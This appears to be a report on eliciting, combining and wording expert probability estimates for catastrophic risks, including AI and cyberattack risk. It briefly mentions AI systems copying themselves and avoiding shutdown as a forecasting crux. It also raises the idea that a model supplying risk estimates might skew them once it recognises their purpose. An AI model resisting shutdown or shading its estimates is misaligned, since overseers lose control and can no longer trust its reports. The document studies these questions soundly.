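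For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the actual ones, the mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With *N* questions, the analyst compares 2*N* × I with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The result is the *calibration score*, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Two invented experts who each answer ten questions might score as follows:

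| | Truth below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Truth above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's 90% intervals missed the true value six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. To get an expert's weight, the analyst multiplies the calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off usually get no weight. An expert therefore can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges. Even if B's information score were three times A's, B would get less than 1% of the total weight.

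Experts who do well on the calibration questions may not do well on the questions that matter. Colson and Cooke examined part of this problem in 2017 with data from 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the combined estimates on the rest, a technique called cross-validation. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

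The advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but only about three quarters as statistically accurate. This may be a poor trade-off for catastrophic risk, because a range that is slightly too narrow can leave out the outcome that does most of the damage. Cooke was also testing his own method, and could test it only on further calibration questions, not on forecasts of catastrophes.

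### Ice sheets and sea level

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are a good case for elicitation because they hold enough ice to raise the sea by many metres, and computer models represent some of the ways they might break up poorly. Bamber and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method with 22 ice-sheet experts to estimate how much the two ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100:

| Warming above pre-industrial levels | Median | Value with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
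|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

In both cases the high value is more than three times the median. Including the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers, the total rise at 5°C had at least a 5% chance of exceeding two metres. Engineers designing a flood barrier would learn little about that possibility from the median.

The experts were also more uncertain than the evidence in the IPCC's 2013 report suggested, mainly because they doubted how quickly the ice might flow into the sea. More research had widened the range, which is reasonable when scientists discover processes they had left out. The IPCC's 2021 report drew on this elicitation for sea-level projections that it labelled "low confidence". The label seems right, since accurate answers about the ice sheets' recent behaviour are weak evidence that someone can judge a collapse nobody has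 observed.

### Combining two estimates that are far apart

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 5%, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. If a £100 million precaution would prevent a £5 billion loss, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 2%. The precaution is therefore worth buying if the institution uses the arithmetic mean, but not if it uses the geometric mean.

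The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. It also prevents a low estimate from cancelling a high one. If the first expert said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to one in 100,000. If any expert answered "impossible", the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said.

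Supporters of geometric averaging usually apply it to odds, which here also gives about 1%. They argue that the arithmetic mean lets one alarmist dominate. When two experts give 0.1% and 10%, their arithmetic mean of about 5% is half the higher estimate but 50 times the lower one. The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both experts accept evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean gives the same result whether the analyst averages before or after the update, but the arithmetic mean gives 35% if the analyst averages first and 27% if the update comes first.

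This inconsistency disappears if the analyst also updates the weights. The new evidence was more likely under the second expert's view than the first's, so her view should now get more weight, and with the correct new weights the answer is 35% either way. The geometric mean suits experts who each hold part of the same evidence and are all somewhat right. The arithmetic mean is better when they hold rival theories, at most one of which can be true, as is more common with unprecedented catastrophes.

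Rival theories are also a good reason to report the two camps separately. The minister in the example would learn that the precaution is clearly worthwhile if one camp is right and clearly not if the other is, and that it may be worth finding out which is right before spending the money. If she were told only "about 5%", she would have no reason to investigate. The report should give each camp's size, typical estimate and main reasons, and the evidence that would change its members' minds. If a decision rule needs a single figure, the analyst can add one and name the method that produced it.

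### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to get superforecasters and specialists in subjects relevant to human extinction to persuade each other, as its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

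The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams of specialists and superforecasters, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The median estimates at the end were still far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
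| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Humanity becomes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument moved neither group much. The rewards may have been too weak for questions about 2100, since no participant could expect to learn who was right. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their records don't settle the argument either.

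This disagreement is easily lost when others cite the result. In the introduction to their survey, Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is the specialists' median, and a reader would not learn that the superforecasters gave a much lower figure.

To investigate the causes of the disagreement, the Institute then brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to find the questions that divided them (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). By the end, the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a similarly drastic collapse) by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean is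 1.5%, but neither mean describes expert opinion in general, because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The Institute found little sign that the sides had misunderstood each other, or that short-term predictions explained much of their disagreement. The sides differed more in their general expectations of the world. The sceptics tended to think drastic change takes a long time and that people adapt to it, while the concerned group thought very capable AI could overturn such historical patterns.

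The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have such severe effects, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come and what form it might take. An assessing body that asked only about extinction by 2100 would have missed this common ground. Assessing bodies should also avoid promising a decision-maker that the next round of AI tests will settle the argument.

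### Expert estimates in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Disagreements may be easier to trace to their source if experts estimate the parts of a risk instead of the whole. The nine-person ransomware panel was part of an attempt to do this. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one AI test to a single factor in a risk model. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to spying by the most capable states.

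Each scenario multiplies four factors to give the expected damage per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The attacker must complete every step, such as getting into a network, moving through it and locking the files, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%.

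The researchers first used past incidents and industry data to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, then had a specialist review the estimates. To check that such a review was more than a formality, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, though the test involved only one person.

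The experts then estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder tasks. To combine their answers, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculated the damage and repeated the process many times. This amounts to an arithmetic average with equal weights. Each result draws on only one expert's estimates, so one person's high estimate of the number of attackers is never combined with another's low estimate of the damage. The average damage in the ransomware scenario was higher than at least three quarters of the results because a minority of very high estimates pulled it up.

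Breaking the risk into parts showed where the experts disagreed. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the probabilities of completing a step. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the researchers can still use the difference to see where better data would help most. They warn that their method is likely to underestimate rare, extremely costly attacks, because the experts gave ranges for average damage. Other assumptions could make the estimates too high, since the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and face no new defences. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

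### Language models in place of experts

The ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. A full elicitation can take up to a month of part-time work, and the nine scenarios together needed thousands of estimates. For the eight scenarios other than ransomware, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

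These stand-ins are cheap and fast, they produce a written reason for every figure, and anyone can rerun them when an assumption changes. Murray and colleagues found that the stand-ins' estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. Using a stand-in could well be better than leaving a factor blank or having one tired analyst fill in a thousand numbers.

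Human experts and stand-ins both assessed the ransomware scenario, so it can be used to judge how far to trust the stand-ins. The stand-ins' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when multiplied through the model, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the stand-ins'. The stand-ins also gave narrower ranges and sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks. The human experts may be wrong too, so the comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy. In an earlier test, the stand-ins agreed closely with only one of two human groups.

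Narrow ranges can even change whether AI appears to raise or lower the expected damage. Current AI increased it in seven of the nine scenarios but appeared to reduce it in the other two, spying by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The stand-ins said that present AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The researchers identify another cause. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average, and the stand-ins often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. The expected damage could therefore fall even if the stand-ins thought AI made little difference to a typical attack.

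Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper concern, which they call *epistemic circularity*, that AI systems are supplying the estimates used to judge the danger of AI systems. In the December 2025 work, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to define the current state of the art on one of their two hacking tests, then asked the same model how much an AI with that ability would help criminals. If a model is wrong about what AI can do, its risk estimates will reflect the mistake. A more capable model might also recognise what the estimates are for and skew them slightly. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and the stand-ins' low figures resemble those of the more cautious human experts. But, as with the panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, agreement among the five roles would not reveal such a bias.

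Because people with the right expertise are so scarce, Jackson and colleagues call for validating the stand-ins further and combining them with human judgement, rather than rejecting them. Cooke's method is one way to validate them, since a language model can easily answer hundreds of calibration questions, although the answers must date from after its training or it may have memorised them. Human experts could then concentrate on the quantities, where the stand-ins differed from them most. An assessing body should also mark which figures came from a language model and name the model, because readers will otherwise assume that an "expert estimate" came from a person.

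## Choosing between a number, a range, a scenario and no estimate

Even with good data and careful experts, an assessing body has to decide how precisely to state a finding. Readers will trust a figure like "3.7%" too much if the body barely understands the risk, but they can't act on a report that says only that the risk is "uncertain". The body should choose a form that is precise enough for the decision but no more precise than its knowledge supports.

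### A ladder of forms

An assessor can choose by starting with the most precise form and moving to less precise ones until reaching one they can defend. Parker and Risbey recommend this procedure, which Risbey and Kandlikar set out for climate assessments in 2007. The examples in the table are invented statements about what cyberattacks will cost a country in 2030.

| Form | What the assessor must be able to defend | Example |
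|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | The upper and lower limits, and the shape of the curve | A probability for every level of cost |
| Bounds | The limits, but not the shape | "A 90% chance of £2 billion to £20 billion" |
| Order of magnitude | A rough size that survives changes in the assumptions | "Billions, rather than hundreds of millions" |
| Direction | Much stronger arguments for a rise than for a fall | "More than today" |
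| Disputed direction | Plausible arguments both ways | "AI may help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse" |
| Effective ignorance | Nothing, because every argument is too weak | "We do not know" |

The shape of a distribution matters a great deal for catastrophes, but it is often the hardest part to defend. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, uses the example of how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC gives a 90% chance of 2–5°C, and he infers from this a 5% chance of more than 5°C. On a bell curve, there would be little chance of more than about 6°C. If the distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, the chance of more than 10°C could be above 1%. Both distributions have the same bounds, so an assessor who can defend only the bounds should state that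 they don't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes could be.

Assessors should also justify the bounds of a range. Parker and Risbey suggest imagining that the true value turns out to be 10% above the upper limit. If the assessor can easily explain how that might happen, the range is too narrow. A range can also be too wide, because a 90% interval should miss the true value about one time in ten.

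They also say that a complete surprise is more likely when a system is complex, when people know little about it or overestimate what they know, when it has surprised them before, or when it faces new circumstances. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica was a complete surprise because scientists had not known about the interaction of chemicals, clouds and sunlight that caused it. Most of these conditions apply to advanced AI. An assessor can't say what the next surprise will be, but if several of the conditions are present, she should widen her range or move down the ladder.

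One assessment can report different findings at different levels of precision. UKHSA rated its influenza scenario but left Disease X unrated, which is close to the least precise level. Assessors need permission to report so little, and Parker and Risbey note that the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty did not offer effective ignorance as an option. But an assessor who could defend bounds should not report only a direction, because that withholds information.

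### The European food-safety guidance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, favours numbers more strongly. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, tell its assessors to put a probability on the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can. They explain in a companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), that verbal descriptions are ambiguous and often imply a judgement about what is acceptable, which is for the decision-maker to make. They add that many decisions compare two quantities, such as how much of a chemical people eat and how much is harmful.

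The probability can be rough, such as "less than 5%". An assessor who is very unsure can start with the whole range from 0% to 100% and remove the parts she doesn't find credible. If she can't remove anything, she has to report the question as inconclusive or unknown.

Some uncertainties may still be impossible to include in the probability. Benford and colleagues ask assessors to describe these next to it, without words such as "minor" or "unlikely". They reason that anyone who can call an uncertainty minor knows something about its size, and so should include it. The probability is conditional on whatever the assessors assumed about the uncertainties they left out. If they made no explicit assumption, they have usually implicitly assumed that those uncertainties have no effect.

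Critics say this approach risks an infinite regress. If an assessor is unsure of her probability, she seems to need a second probability to express that doubt, then a third to express her doubt about the second. Under the guidance, she avoids this by widening her range until it also covers her doubts about her own judgement.

Every EFSA panel and unit tried a draft of the guidance on at least one assessment over a year, so it is workable. In a *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, the working group agreed its probability ranges by consensus instead of calculating them, so they are open to the usual problems of committees, such as deference to senior members. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that officials at a 2021 workshop found accessible information on uncertainty useful.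 Neither the trial nor the workshop shows that the probabilities were accurate.

### The case for a single number

In spring 2011, American officials gave President Obama estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that such probabilities "disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

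Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for choosing between courses of action, a range is logically no different from a single number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. One urn contains 40% red marbles and another contains 80%, and you can't tell which is which. Your chance of winning is

½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%

and you should bet exactly as you would on one urn with 60% red marbles. In the same way, an official who thinks that estimates of 40% and 80% are equally plausible should act on 60%.

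Friedman and Zeckhauser would still report confidence, in the sense of how far the estimate might move in response to new information. For example, two teams each give a 60% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. The first team has exhausted its sources and expects to stay near 60%. The second is waiting for surveillance results that have a 60% chance of raising its estimate to 90% and a 40% chance of cutting it to 15%. The president has more reason to wait for the second team's results. A later paper, *Analytic Confidence* (2017), distinguishes this responsiveness from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Analysts use "confidence" for all three, although an estimate can score well on one and badly on another.

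Phillips-Robins makes a similar case for policy on catastrophes. Someone can refuse a bookmaker's bet, but a regulator can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing about dangerous research is also a choice, and a bad one if the risk is high enough. He concludes that officials always work with implicit probabilities and would do better to state and improve them. But when a policy depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he thinks the calculation isn't enough and wants officials to support it with a plausible argument in words.

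These arguments prove less than they seem to. A choice shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. Someone who buys the earlier £100 million precaution against a £5 billion loss must put the probability above 2%, but it could be 3% or 30%. Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim also works best for a single event. Two estimates of 1% per plant can imply very different risks for a fleet of 100, as in the earlier example of two reactor assessors.

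### The case against a single number

In "Keep it complex", a 2010 article in *Nature*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that experts should resist pressure to give a single definitive answer. He compared dozens of studies of the risks of different energy technologies. Individual studies often gave precise results, but these varied so much between studies that they could support very different rankings of the technologies. He therefore wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning it would set out several reasonable answers and the assumptions that lead to each.

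When advice gives several answers, politicians may pick whichever suits them. They can do the same with single numbers by choosing which expert to rely on. If the advice lists the assumptions behind each answer, politicians at least have to defend the assumptions they chose.

Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who hold that people can discuss catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation only through stories. Some intelligence analysts have milder doubts about numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites research in which Canadian analysts were reluctant to use them, partly because they found them hard to calculate when knowledge was poor and partly because they feared misleading readers.

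Defenders of *imprecise probability* give a range or a set of probabilities when the evidence does not fix a single value. The statistician Peter Walley explained the idea in terms of bets. For example, if a ticket pays £1 in the event of a disaster, someone whose probability for the disaster is exactly 10% should buy the ticket at any price below 10p and sell it at any price above. Someone whose probability is 5–20% should buy it below 5p and sell it above 20p, but is not committed to either between those prices.

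Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, pointed out that most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake. If you pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, you seem to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If you also pay extra to bet on black, you seem to think the same about black, and both can't be true. A defender of imprecise probability would reply that you have no single probability for the unknown urn and are avoiding a bet whose odds you don't know. She would also question the first step in the argument about bin Laden, because the answer of 60% depends on treating the estimates of 40% and 80% as equally plausible, and an official may have no reason to do so.

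A more serious objection to ranges is that wide ones can fail to settle a decision. A range of 3–20% is enough to justify the £100 million precaution, because every value is above the 2% threshold. But a range of 0.1–10% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the official needs some further rule to decide. Defenders can reply that the evidence in this case does leave the decision open, and that reporting "5%" would hide this.

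Very wide ranges can also make it impossible to learn from evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a range of 0% to 100%, then finds evidence that multiplies the odds of a disaster by ten. A starting value of 1% becomes about 9%, and 50% becomes about 91%. But values extremely close to zero stay close to zero, so the range still runs from 0% to 100%. To learn from the evidence, the analyst must begin by ruling out some probabilities, which takes the kind of judgement that imprecise probability was supposed to avoid.

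An assessing body can report a range, add a best estimate when it has a reason to favour one value, and explain what evidence would change that estimate. If it has no such reason but chooses the midpoint anyway, it makes part of the decision for the decision-maker.

A debate over how to estimate the risk of human extinction suggests that the quality of the analysis may matter more than its form. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox found no single best method, but complained that researchers often relied on poorly made estimates when better ones existed. Baum replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). In the paper's summary, he warns that quick calculations are tempting and their flaws easy to miss, and says that decision-makers are often less interested in the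 numbers than in what they can learn from the analysis. In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues agreed with him that rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but thought that the field could easily improve both rigour and ease of use.

### How the IPCC reported sea-level rise

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that under its highest-emissions scenario, sea level would be 26 to 59 cm higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999. This range excluded future rapid changes in how ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought too little was known to estimate them. The report stated the omission and warned that it could not give an upper limit for the rise. But a planner who copied only the range into a design document would have treated 59 cm as roughly the worst case.

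In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that under very high emissions, a sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 was "likely" (at least 66%). It also drew a dashed line on its chart for a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome in which the ice sheets break up quickly, and warned that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. The dashed line is an improvement because it shows planners what the likely range omits. However, it has no probability attached, so readers may ignore it or treat it as a forecast.

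Kopp and colleagues (2023) reviewed how the IPCC and regional bodies had presented these uncertainties, and how planners simplified them. They explain that the 2021 report presented its projections so that people reusing them would keep both the measurable uncertainty and the *ambiguity*, the part that scientists cannot reliably measure. Many of them had worked on that report, so their paper is better evidence of what the panel intended than of whether it succeeded.

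A *probability box* shows both kinds of uncertainty in one figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods give these chances of the sea rising by more than a certain amount by 2100:

| Rise of more than | Method without rapid ice loss | Method with rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 95% | 98% |
| 1 m | 17% | 40% |
| 1.2 m | 5% | 30% |
| 1.5 m | 1% | 20% |
| 2.3 m | Under 0.1% | 5% |

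Plotting each column gives a curve, and the box is the area between the two curves. The true probabilities could follow any curve inside the box. The chance that the sea exceeds 1.5 metres, for example, is between 1% and 20%. An engineer can also start with a probability and read off a range of heights. The height that the sea has a 5% chance of exceeding is between 1.2 and 2.3 metres.

How useful the box is depends on the decision. If a city will accept a 25% chance that the sea rises above a 1.5-metre barrier, the barrier is high enough by either method. If it will accept only 0.5%, the barrier is too low by either method. If its limit is 5%, the two methods give different answers, so the city must either find out more about the ice or decide how cautious to be.

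The IPCC's scientists used probability boxes in 2021 to combine different ice-sheet projections. Assessors can also calculate with bounds directly. Benford and colleagues give the example of a chemical in food. If there is less than a 10% chance that its concentration exceeds 10 mg per kg, and less than a 5% chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kg of the food a day, there is less than a 15% chance that the person's intake of the chemical exceeds 2 mg a day. This holds whether or not the two quantities are independent. With many inputs, though, such bounds can become too wide to be useful.

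### How a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations report risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and impact bands on the other. Some multiply the two band numbers to get a score. In the example below, a likelihood of 1–5% is band 3 and 5–25% is band 4. An impact of 201–1,000 deaths is band 4, and anything above 1,000 is band 5, the highest.

| | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Score | Expected deaths |
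|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 6% (band 4) | 250 (band 4) | 16 | 15 |
| Risk B | 4% (band 3) | 1,000,000 (band 5) | 15 | 40,000 |

Risk A gets the higher score, although risk B has more than 2,500 times as many expected deaths. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in a 2008 paper, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", that errors of this kind result from the format itself. He found that when more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. That pattern is common among catastrophes, since small disasters usually happen more often than large ones.

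Better scoring can remove much of the error in this example. Each band is about five times the one below it, so adding the band numbers approximates likelihood times impact better than multiplying the band numbers does. Adding gives both risks a score of 8. The rest of the error comes from the open-ended top band. If the impact bands continued upwards in steps of five, a million deaths would be in band 9, and risk B would score 12 while the other risk still scored 8. But two risks in the same cell can still differ in expected impact by a factor of about 25, because likelihood and impact can each vary fivefold within a cell. A matrix can help people discuss a long list of risks, but an assessing body should not use it alone to rank them or divide a budget.

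### Scenarios for AI

Many assessors of AI risk use scenarios because there are so few past cases to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes different paths that AI progress could take by 2030, including a slowdown and a rapid acceleration, without giving each a probability. A government can use such scenarios to check whether its plans would work in every case. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for each one, and readers may assume that all the scenarios are equally likely.

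*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a more quantitative approach, using methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. A tool then combines the results into a report card. The bands are roughly order-of-magnitude estimates, which suit a field where few people could defend a figure as precise as 3.7%.

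Combining many bands is difficult because the chance of at least one harm depends on how the harms are related, as with the 18 risks in the Delphi study. If an assessor gives each of 20 harms a 0.1–1% chance, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. An overall rating would be misleading unless it included that range or an explicit assumption about how the harms are related.

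Probabilities are of little help for a harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that one team first write detailed stories about possible AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers use a summary of the results. The two groups repeat the process to identify and estimate some of the harms that nobody had previously imagined.

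American terrorism insurers already do something similar. For one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An insurer can use these details to check which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area, which it couldn't do if the scenario were just "a terrorist attack".

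The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss over a period of time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. For example, a country's records might show one £1 billion AI accident every ten years, which gives an expected loss of £100 million a year. If the writers then describe a £200 billion failure that has never happened, and the underwriters give it a 0.2% chance each year, it adds £400 million. An assessor who used only the records would have missed four fifths of the expected loss.

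That extra £400 million depends on the underwriters' 0.2%, which nobody can check against a record. Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, although each detail makes events less likely to match it exactly. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which may help stop a writer's enthusiasm from influencing the probabilities. They also argue that careful estimates can reduce excessive fear by giving implausible stories little weight. Their evidence for the method's benefits is a mathematical model with simplifying assumptions, not a trial with real underwriters. An assessing body that adopts the method should publish each scenario's probability and loss separately, and state that the total excludes anything the writers did not imagine.

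## Wording findings and writing the summary

After an assessing body has chosen between a number, a range and a scenario, it still has to word the finding so that readers understand it as intended. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that produced the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he learned that an official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, he asked his colleagues what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

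### How the IPCC rates a finding

The IPCC tries to prevent such misunderstandings by defining its terms in advance. Its guidance note of 2010 takes authors through three steps:

1. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate how far the scientific community agrees, as low, medium or high.
2. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they may report just those two ratings.
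3. If statistics, models or a formal expert elicitation can support a probability, they add a likelihood term. They should normally do this only when confidence is high or very high, and otherwise they must state the confidence level as well.

Suppose a team is assessing whether heavy rainfall will increase in some region by 2050. If it has forty good studies and nearly all point to an increase, it can report high confidence. If its models also support a probability of 93%, it can call the increase "very likely". With only three studies that agree, it might report medium confidence and no likelihood. The guidance gives no formula for choosing a confidence level, so two teams with the same evidence can choose different ones.

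The likelihood terms do have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" means at least 66%, not 66–90%. Confidence levels have no percentages, and the guidance tells authors not to treat them as probabilities. Under the previous guidance, from 2005, "high confidence" meant "about 8 out of 10 chance", so the phrase has different meanings in the IPCC's 2007 and 2013 reports.

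### The same words on three scales

Intelligence services define their terms too. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British ones use a "probability yardstick", shown here as the Ministry of Defence published it in 2023.

| Term | IPCC | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
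| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–5% |

American and British intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it only "more likely than not". A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for a 22% chance.

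British ministers can encounter this problem within their own government. The national risk register gives its pandemic scenario a 5–25% chance over five years, which is the second-highest of its five likelihood bands. On the yardstick, most of that range is "highly unlikely" or "unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, because a 15% chance is low for an ordinary event but high for a catastrophe. However, they could lead a minister to opposite conclusions.

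None of these scales works well for very rare events. The lowest British term, "remote chance", covers both 4% and one in a billion. The earlier £100 million precaution is worth buying at 4% but not at one in a billion. An assessing body should give probabilities below a few per cent as numbers, even if it can defend only an order of magnitude.

Unlike the IPCC, American analysts also have a rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

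### How readers interpret the terms

A definition in an annex only helps if readers use it. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with 223 volunteers, who read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed next to each probability term.

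Readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, giving "very likely" a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their estimates also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. The table made little difference, but estimates were closer to the intended ranges when the sentence included the numbers.

Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One of the eight sentences stated that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC meant a probability of at least 90%, but most people put it around 70%, which implied about a 30% chance that the IPCC was wrong instead of at most 10%. As before, printing the range beside the term brought people closer to the intended meaning, and the pattern was similar across languages.

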